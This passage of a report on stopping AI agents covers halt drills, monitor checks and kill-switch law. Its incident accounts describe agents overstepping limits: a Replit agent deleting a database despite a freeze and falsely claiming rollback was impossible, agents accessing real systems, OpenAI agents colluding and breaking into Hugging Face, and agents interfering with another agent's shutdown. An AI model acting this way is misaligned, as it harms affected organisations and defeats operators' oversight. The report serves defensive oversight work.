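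At every stage, a single duplicate should return the assistant to the previous stage without a meeting. The insurer should write this rule before the restart begins, because staff who have spent two weeks restoring a system will be tempted to explain away the first new error.

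## What has prevented timely halts in practice

In the incidents of 2025 and 2026 where a halt came late or not at all, some agents did their damage within seconds. In other cases nobody noticed for weeks, and in one, staff investigated an alert and let the agents continue. A slow stop mechanism was seldom the main problem. The companies involved wrote most of the accounts, and incidents that were never detected are missing, so these cases can show why halts fail but not how often they do.

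### A code freeze that no software enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was developing an application with an AI programming agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live production database. According to Lemkin's public posts, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

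Lemkin ordered the freeze before the deletion, so a late decision was not the cause. A freeze is also a reasonable safe state, like the read-only state described earlier for the claims assistant. But Lemkin's freeze existed only as text sent to the model. No component between the agent and the database blocked changes during the freeze, and the agent still had write access to the live data.

Models do not always comply when told to stop, so a stop has to remove the agent's ability to act. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is worth little if the software connecting the model to files and accounts still lets the agent use its tools.

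The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion by rolling the database back, but he tried and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or waited until the old copy expired.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced two changes. The first automatically separates the development database from the live one, which protects the live data even if the user never declares a freeze. The second is a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change the code, so users don't have to rely on the model to respect a freeze.

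### Credentials that allowed more than the task needed

A more recent deletion happened too fast for anyone to order a halt. Ev Kontsevoy of Teleport reports in TechInformed that an agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds.

None of the stops described so far would have been fast enough. OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds after someone gives the order, and Deochake's heartbeats can take up to 40. If the database had checked with the issuer before every command, a revocation would have taken effect at once, but someone would still have had to notice the problem and order it within those nine seconds.

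The outcome therefore depended on what access the agent had when it started. If its access had covered the database but not the backups, PocketOS could have restored most of its data. Kontsevoy doesn't explain what task the agent had, so it's hard to tell how much access it needed. But few tasks require permission to delete a database and every copy of it.

A credential can also be too broad because too many agents share it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an internal service that supplied software packages to AI agents during training and testing. By design, many research workloads used the same credential for it. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the credential let them leave files for one another, and they began exchanging messages through the service. An agent that only needs to download packages doesn't need permission to write files that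 other agents can read.

A shared credential is also harder to revoke, because revoking it stops every other agent that uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, after agents had taken control of the service.

### Isolation that nobody had verified

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a developer tests how capable a model is before release by asking it to break into machines on a made-up network. This is safe only if the network has no connection to the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs in which the network did have such a connection.

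Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left the machines online. Claude treated the real systems of three organisations as part of the exercise and gained unauthorised access to them. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

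The sentence about internet access in the prompt did not isolate the machines, and it probably made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

Testing for internet access directly would have taken little effort. Before each run, a script inside the environment can try to contact an outside address, and the software can block the run if the connection succeeds. This can't rule out every other route, but here the connection was open, so even a crude test would probably have found it. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet route before testing began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

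Reading the records afterwards is a much weaker safeguard. Anthropic had to review 141,006 runs to find the six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 50 per cent chance would have required a sample of roughly 15,400.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular could have stopped the runs in progress, because neither company knew about the open connection. In one incident, Claude published a harmful software package to a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

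The models did not reliably stop themselves either. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older model continued even though it recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better but cautions that three isolated incidents are too few to establish this.

Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone there knew there was something to stop. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that same Thursday and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified the organisations on Monday, although it could reach only two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

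### Discovery weeks or months later

Late discovery is common among the published cases. The next table includes two incidents from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. One involved Google's Gemini model and three companies. In the other, an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days.

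| Incident | Action | Discovery by the operator | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reaches three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July |
| Gemini enters three companies | May | – | – | Confirmed in September |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 15 September | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 20 July |
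| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | About 28 September | – | – |

All dates are in 2026. A dash marks a date missing from TechRadar's article. "Containment" means the first effective measure by the operator or, for the Medicare portal, by the agency that runs it.

The Hugging Face row needs a qualification, because the victim ended the attack before the operator knew about it. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in and said it had informed law enforcement. According to The Record, the company didn't yet know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

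A victim in that position can close its own systems, but it can't stop the agent at its source or know whether the agent is also attacking somebody else. Only the operator can do that, and in this case the operator didn't discover that the agent was its own until a week after the attack.

### Eighty-eight days in the Medicare case

The delay in the Medicare case is unusually well documented because Australia's government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September.

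| Step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the incident in its records | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Somebody reads the email | 11 September | 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the fault and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |

The total is 88 days. The delay before the email was 83 days in Australian time. News reports usually give it as 84, counting from an American date to an Australian one.

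OpenAI's discovery took longest, and came only when the company searched back through billions of training and test runs. The 29 days it then took to notify the agencies are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early notice may contain mistakes, but it lets the receiving organisation restrict access while it waits for the details. Anthropic took only three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations after identifying its incidents.

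The email then went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracts hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the company's protocols weren't good enough. An organisation whose systems agents may reach needs a contact who answers within hours, and the operator needs to know who that is before an incident.

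Faster notice would not have prevented the original access, which took about an hour, but it would have led to the fault being closed sooner, so that nobody else could use it. The harm seems to have been limited. Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, but that the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact.

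Monitoring software could have stopped the agent earlier. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and Tom's Hardware reports that the portal repeatedly blocked it. The software could have counted those refusals and ended the task after three, for example. This would also interrupt some harmless research, because ordinary websites often refuse automated visitors, but a task about public spending figures can wait for someone to review it.

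Late notice can also leave the affected organisation without the evidence it needs, because companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. Under that limit, a record from 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the fault. Its staff were still reviewing logs on 18 September. In the Gemini incident, Google took about four months to confirm what had happened, by which time 90-day logs would have been deleted.

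### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff had evidence of a problem well before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- **About 26 May:** an internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required.
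- **5 July:** after another alert, staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of the package service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** cybersecurity evaluations resume.
- **8 July:** agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** a further alert leads staff to the connection with Hugging Face, and they stop the evaluation.

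The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so there was plenty of time to act. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. One plausible reason is that staff thought tracing the alert to a hacking test explained it, since such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

Under the threshold formula, that explanation should not have been enough to justify continuing. Pausing an evaluation wastes some computing time and delays a result, but staff can run it again later. Because a pause does so little harm, even a small chance that the agents were getting out of their test environment would have justified one until someone had ruled that out.

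The halt of 5 July is more instructive, because it came in time. Staff stopped the agents' access six days before the break-in, blocked the routes they knew about, and let the evaluations resume after two days. The agents soon found another route. OpenAI didn't yet understand how widely the agents were cooperating, so it had no control that would have worked against an unknown fault.

Part of the problem was that information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. An internal team saw the agents' messages in late May. About 40 days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the messages or understand why they mattered. The company adds that such behaviour doesn't clearly fit the usual definition of a safety or a security incident. If each team thinks a problem belongs to another, nobody has a clear duty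 to stop the work.

OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It is also working on software that ends an evaluation if the people it alerts don't respond within a short time. This software wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because staff responded and decided the run could continue.

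OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to halt them, even if the alert and the decision each took half an hour. But this is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, and it assumes that staff would have acted on the alert.

The public has only OpenAI's account of the decision to continue on 27 June and the halt of 5 July, because the independent investigation didn't cover those dates. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack,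 according to Homeland Security Newswire. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

After 20 July, the company also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the particular model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. The nine-day delay did not affect the break-in, which came earlier, but it shows why a stop order needs a complete list of running copies. OpenAI's later stopping system addresses this by requiring research jobs to register.

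Reluctance to stop is not unique to AI companies. Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its router, and Cruise decided to keep its fleet on the road after the collision.

### Whether an emergency stop comes too late

Some experts think these incidents call for giving agents less access rather than building a better emergency stop. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly led work on machine-learning ethics at X, told the BBC that talk of a big off switch lets the industry avoid the structural problem. Zee News quotes her describing that problem as agents "being given tools and credentials they do not need". Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, also blames excessive access and considers a kill switch too late. Kontsevoy argues that a properly governed agent never receives the ability to break the rules, so there is "nothing to kill".

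Supporters of an emergency stop reply that prevention will sometimes fail. No one can write a permission rule for a fault they haven't discovered, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu stresses that OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability.

The cases can partly settle this. The next table covers whether a policy check, a different arrangement of credentials or a safe state would have changed the outcome of each case. It omits the Gemini incident and the false police tip because TechRadar's article gives too little detail about their causes.

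| Case | Policy check | Credentials | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, by refusing changes during the freeze | Yes, if the freeze had removed write access | Yes, if software had enforced it |
| PocketOS | Yes, with a rule against deleting live data or backups | Narrower access, yes; revocation, no | Only if in force beforehand |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes, by blocking all outside connections | Probably not | Yes, if runs couldn't start until a test confirmed isolation |
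| Medicare portal | Probably, by limiting the agent to published pages | No | Only if repeated refusals had ended the task automatically |
| Hugging Face | Uncertain, since agents got around the existing controls | Partly | Yes, if evaluations had stayed stopped after 5 July |

The two database deletions support the critics. An emergency stop that depended on a person would have come too late for PocketOS, and Lemkin had already ordered the agent to change nothing. In both cases, denying the agent permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion, however badly the model behaved.

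The critics' diagnosis fits the other cases less well, at least on credentials. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its agent had used no private account or password, so there was no credential to narrow or revoke. The Anthropic models didn't start with credentials for the organisations they entered. These agents instead had too much access to the outside world. In Anthropic's case, a test of the connection would have revealed this. OpenAI's agent may have needed the internet for its research, but it should have had a check on what it did there.

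The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest case for being able to stop agents that have already escaped. The agents were using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users and were publicly available online. OpenAI could revoke its own credentials, as it did on 5 July, but only Hugging Face could revoke these. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them when OpenAI sent it the credentials on 20 July. Stopping the evaluations between 8 July, when the agents got back online, and 11 July would have prevented the break-in, whatever credentials the agents had found.

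Even there, the critics have a point about access. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the package service in that research environment and later removed the service entirely, which suggests the agents could have worked without it, at least for a while. But OpenAI did this only after the break-in showed how much the service mattered, and an organisation can't count on identifying every such service beforehand.

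The case also weakens the argument for spending mainly on a faster shutoff. OpenAI's staff could have ended the evaluation on 27 June, and they cut off the agents on 5 July. An instant shutoff would not have changed the advice to continue or the decision to resume. A rule requiring a pause until someone had explained the alert, and separate approval for the restart, would have been much more likely to change them.

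Chowdhury also calls for independent testing and "effective shutdown capabilities", so her position is less one-sided than the dispute suggests. She objects to treating the switch as a substitute for limiting access. On this view, the insurer would remove the claims assistant's permission to delete records even if it could stop the assistant in seconds. It would also keep the switch after removing the permission, because it might have overlooked another way for the assistant to do harm.

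## Testing the halt and meeting legal requirements

An organisation can find out whether its emergency stop works only by using it. OpenAI expected its training run in September 2026 to stop automatically, but it didn't. A test could have revealed the problem when nothing was at stake.

Homeland Security Newswire describes one such test, the stand-down drill. The organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article advises giving agents no access until they have passed, and testing them as a team. An experiment reported in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* gives one reason to test them together. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested whether agents running on 17 AI models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The agents interfered in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared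 with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how often an insurer's agents would interfere.

### A drill from start to finish

Before the drill, the insurer's security team and claims managers agree on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* recommends this for cyberattack exercises, because one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment. The insurer might require that the agents make no payments, send no messages and change no records more than 60 seconds after the halt order, and that every system refuses their credentials from then on.

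The drill leader sets up a copy of the claims system with all twelve instances of the assistant and the fraud-check agent. The claims are invented, and the bank accounts and email addresses belong to the insurer, so an action that escapes the halt does no harm. Some work should already be waiting in queues. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests that a broadband provider include a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraw permission halfway through the task. The insurer could use a payment in the 6 p.m. batch and a few letters in the mail queue.

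The drill leader tells the duty manager to stop the assistant at a randomly chosen moment, without warning, while the agents are working. This drill measures how long the order takes to spread and how long actions under way take to finish. A longer version starts with a planted fault, such as a batch of duplicate invoices, and also measures how long it takes to detect the fault and decide to stop the assistant.

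The evidence should come from the receiving systems' own logs. Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard isn't enough, and TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. Each log entry has to identify the agent, or staff can't separate its payments from everyone else's. The leader can also send a labelled look-up to every system at the moment of the order, so that staff can correct for differences between the systems' clocks.

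Suppose the leader gives the order at 2:00:00 p.m. and the dashboard reports "all agents stopped" 30 seconds later. At 2:10, the logs contain these invented results:

| Receiving system | Effects after the order | Last effect | Old credential at 2:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 14 payments | 2:00:29 | Refused |
| Claims database | 9 changes | 2:00:12 | Refused |
| Mail system | 6 letters | 2:08:40 | Refused |
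| Invoice archive | 60 look-ups | Still continuing | Accepted |

The drill has failed. Nobody paused the mail queue, so letters written before the halt order were still going out up to ten minutes after it. The fraud-check agent has its own token and is still reading invoices. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a similar failure in an imaginary military supply system, where the main screen shows that the order was received while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments.

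The payment service met the 60-second limit, but 14 payments still went out. If all of them had been duplicates of €1,840, the insurer would have overpaid by €25,760. The insurer should therefore count the effects as well as time them.

The leader can't end the drill at 2:10, because some tokens last an hour and the payment batch leaves at 6 p.m. Someone has to keep watching the logs until the batch has gone. Staff also try to renew each credential.

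The *Eurasia Review* article also proposes requiring operators to show that they can continue essential work without the AI. For the insurer, that means having clerks handle urgent claims by hand during the drill. Afterwards, a named person must fix each failure, and the repair must be checked in another drill.

### Breaking the checks on purpose

The insurer runs an ordinary drill on the assumption that the policy decision point, the monitors and the stop mechanism are working. It should also disable each of them in the test system and see what the agents can still do.

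| Fault to introduce | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The decision point is off | The enforcement point refuses payments |
| The decision point takes 20 seconds to reply | The enforcement point stops waiting and refuses |
| The reply contains no clear verdict | The enforcement point refuses |
| One of two decision points has last week's rules | Staff get an alert, and that decision point stops approving payments |
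| The duplicate-payment monitor stops working | Payments pause |
| The staff login system is down | The duty manager can still order the stop |

Slow replies should have a separate test because developers may have handled a missing decision point correctly but overlooked a delayed reply. For example, the software might send the payment again after each timeout. The test should continue through the decision point's recovery, since the enforcement point could then release all the held payments at once without rechecking them.

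A broken monitor is easy to miss because it produces no alerts, and a working monitor also produces none when nothing is wrong. At the Buncefield oil depot, a failed sensor left the operator without an alarm. To detect such a failure, the insurer can send a fake duplicate payment through the monitor every hour and pause real payments if no alert follows.

### What to measure

Suppose the insurer runs ten drills that each begin with a planted fault, and the halts take 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 12 and 41 minutes. The median is 8 minutes, but letters wait only ten minutes in the queue, so two of the halts came too late. The slowest happened during a shift change. The insurer should therefore report the slowest time beside the median and compare the slowest with the deadline.

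The slowest halt in ten drills may be much faster than the worst case. The chance that ten independent drills include none of the slowest 5 per cent of halts is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 59 drills.

Real halts can be timed too. According to *Eurasia Review*, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That hour starts at detection, so it can't be compared directly with the ten drill times.

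The insurer also needs to know what share of the agents' possible action paths the drills cover. If it lists 40 paths by which an agent can change something or disclose data, and the drills have tested 34, coverage is 85 per cent. The report should name the other six, because one direct path into the claims database may matter more than all the others. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says an emergency control may have to interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. The drills should cover those links too.

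Two kinds of false halt are worth counting: stops triggered by false alerts, and stops that affect agents the halt order didn't name. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary.

The last measurement is the time from the stop order to normal service. Staff who know they can restart quickly have less reason to hesitate before ordering a stop. If practice shortened the full stop in the earlier example and cut its cost from €20,000 to €2,000, the probability of duplicate payments needed to justify it would fall from about 60 per cent to about 6 per cent (2,000 / 33,120).

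### How little a few successes prove

If a halt fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in n independent drills is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

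| Drills without a failure | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Thirty clean drills are therefore consistent with a stop that fails almost one time in ten. A single failure in 30 raises the upper bound to about 15 per cent. An insurer that holds one drill a month needs two and a half years to reach 30, and 25 years to reach 300. It can automate a smaller test that runs every night, but this tests only the software, so evidence about how people respond will remain scarce.

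The formula also assumes that the drills are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose revocation fails whenever the credential issuer is overloaded, which happens on one day in ten. If the insurer holds 30 drills on separate, randomly chosen days, the chance of missing the fault is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 per cent. If it holds all 30 on the same day, the chance is 90 per cent. When the drills miss the fault, the report contains 30 successes under either schedule.

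Drills have other things in common, such as the same script, duty manager or quiet time of the week, and staff learn to recognise a drill. The insurer can vary the hour, the people and the agent it stops. Even then, results from before a major software update are weaker evidence about the current system. Drills also won't reveal a copy of the agent that is missing from the inventory unless someone searches for it.

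### What NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term.

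The practices concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes them. The insurer's stop has to work whether or not prompt injection is the cause, since staff often won't know the cause when they order the stop.

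The agencies recommend building ways to rapidly block, contain or end an agent's activity, and practising them in drills. After an incident, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs, revoke any credentials the agent accessed and pause similar agents, which may share the fault. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down another version from the same model family.

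The agencies also want operators to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, as The Vanguard USA reports. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. Under a strict policy, a fault in the monitoring software also interrupts useful work, so operators will probably want a second monitor.

Before a restart, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted network addresses, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check, for example by replaying the incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it, and they should record who accepted the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect later.

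The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. An insurer can use the restart checks with little change, but it has no model weights to preserve and usually can't inspect a vendor's model.

In *TechRadar*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga criticises the document because its practice on monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the identity systems that issue and record an agent's credentials. The executive also criticises it for addressing the laboratories rather than the organisations their agents break into. It tells a laboratory to revoke credentials under its own control, which leaves the victim to find and cancel the rest.

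The criticism is mostly fair, though the agencies don't ignore either subject. They recommend limiting agents' access and refer to a separate NIST report on protecting identity tokens. They also tell laboratories to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't the final target, but they say little about what a notified organisation should then do.

Participants in a workshop NIST held in May warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several services, and NIST's report on the workshop lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and may organise exercises, but MeriTalk notes that NIST has set no deadlines.

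### The European duty does not apply yet

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article sets no maximum stopping time and doesn't define a safe state, so a provider has to choose and justify both.

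Vendors sometimes present this duty as current law. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), published on 27 July, includes a statement that the Act "now requires" a way to bring a high-risk system to a safe halt. That was wrong when it appeared, and it is still wrong in December 2026. On the same 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from:

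- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates

Even then, the duty may not cover the claims assistant. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but probably not the payment of claims for burst pipes. The insurer should get legal advice before relying on this interpretation, particularly if it later uses the assistant for health policies.

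The same statement in *Help Net Security* cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under Manage 2.4 of the framework, organisations should have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalty itself, but a customer can make it binding through a contract.

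### The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when the bill would otherwise lapse and have to be reintroduced.

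The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted by its sponsor, covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a Reed Smith lawyer says that few companies will reach that threshold, so the bill shouldn't affect everyday deployers.

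The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules. Covered companies would have to:

- keep the ability to stop a model's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down
- report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it

Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force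 meanwhile.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. A regulator could argue that the test stopped being structured when the agents left their environment, but the text is unclear on this.

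Supporters of Representatives Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill include The AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network expects reliable controls to speed up adoption because customers will trust agents that developers can stop.

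Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, opposes a mandatory kill switch in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that the government could use the switch quickly enough, and fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. He also warns that a government could abuse its power to shut off a communications technology, and that American developers would fall behind foreign rivals.

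His doubt about speed seems justified for the emergency orders. The agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, while the bill allows 15 days for a report and requires the department to consult other officials before it acts. The duty to keep a working switch is more useful, because the company can use the switch without waiting for an order. But the bill does not require regular drills, so a company might not learn that its switch is broken until an emergency. The department could require them in its rules.

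California is considering that kind of check. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, with continuing independent verification that the shutoffs work. The order places no new duty on developers.

A shutdown order could also disrupt the workflows of the developer's customers overnight, as Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The insurer's drills should therefore include one in which its supplier cuts off the model without notice.

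Other US proposals are also unsettled. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

### A list for an assessor

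An assessor can ask for the following evidence whether or not any of these laws apply.

| What the organisation should show | Evidence that would satisfy an assessor |
|---|---|
| The stop reaches every copy | An inventory that matches a search of the running systems, including sub-agents |
| The halt beats the deadline | The slowest measured stopping time beside the worst-case deadline for each action |
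| Effects cease | Logs from every receiving system, covering the longest queue and token lifetime |
| Access is gone | Timed records of refused renewals and refused look-ups for each credential |
| Checks fail closed | Results of tests with the decision point off, slow and unclear |
| A silent monitor leads to a pause | A record of a missing test alert and the pause that followed |
| Somebody can always give the order | A rota with deputies, and at least one unannounced drill at night |
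| Work can continue and restart safely | Timed manual work, a replay of the fault and a signed restart decision |
| The drill results support the claimed reliability | The number of drills, all failures, and the dates, staff and software versions involved |
| Legal claims are current | A dated analysis that separates duties in force from future duties, bills and voluntary guidance |
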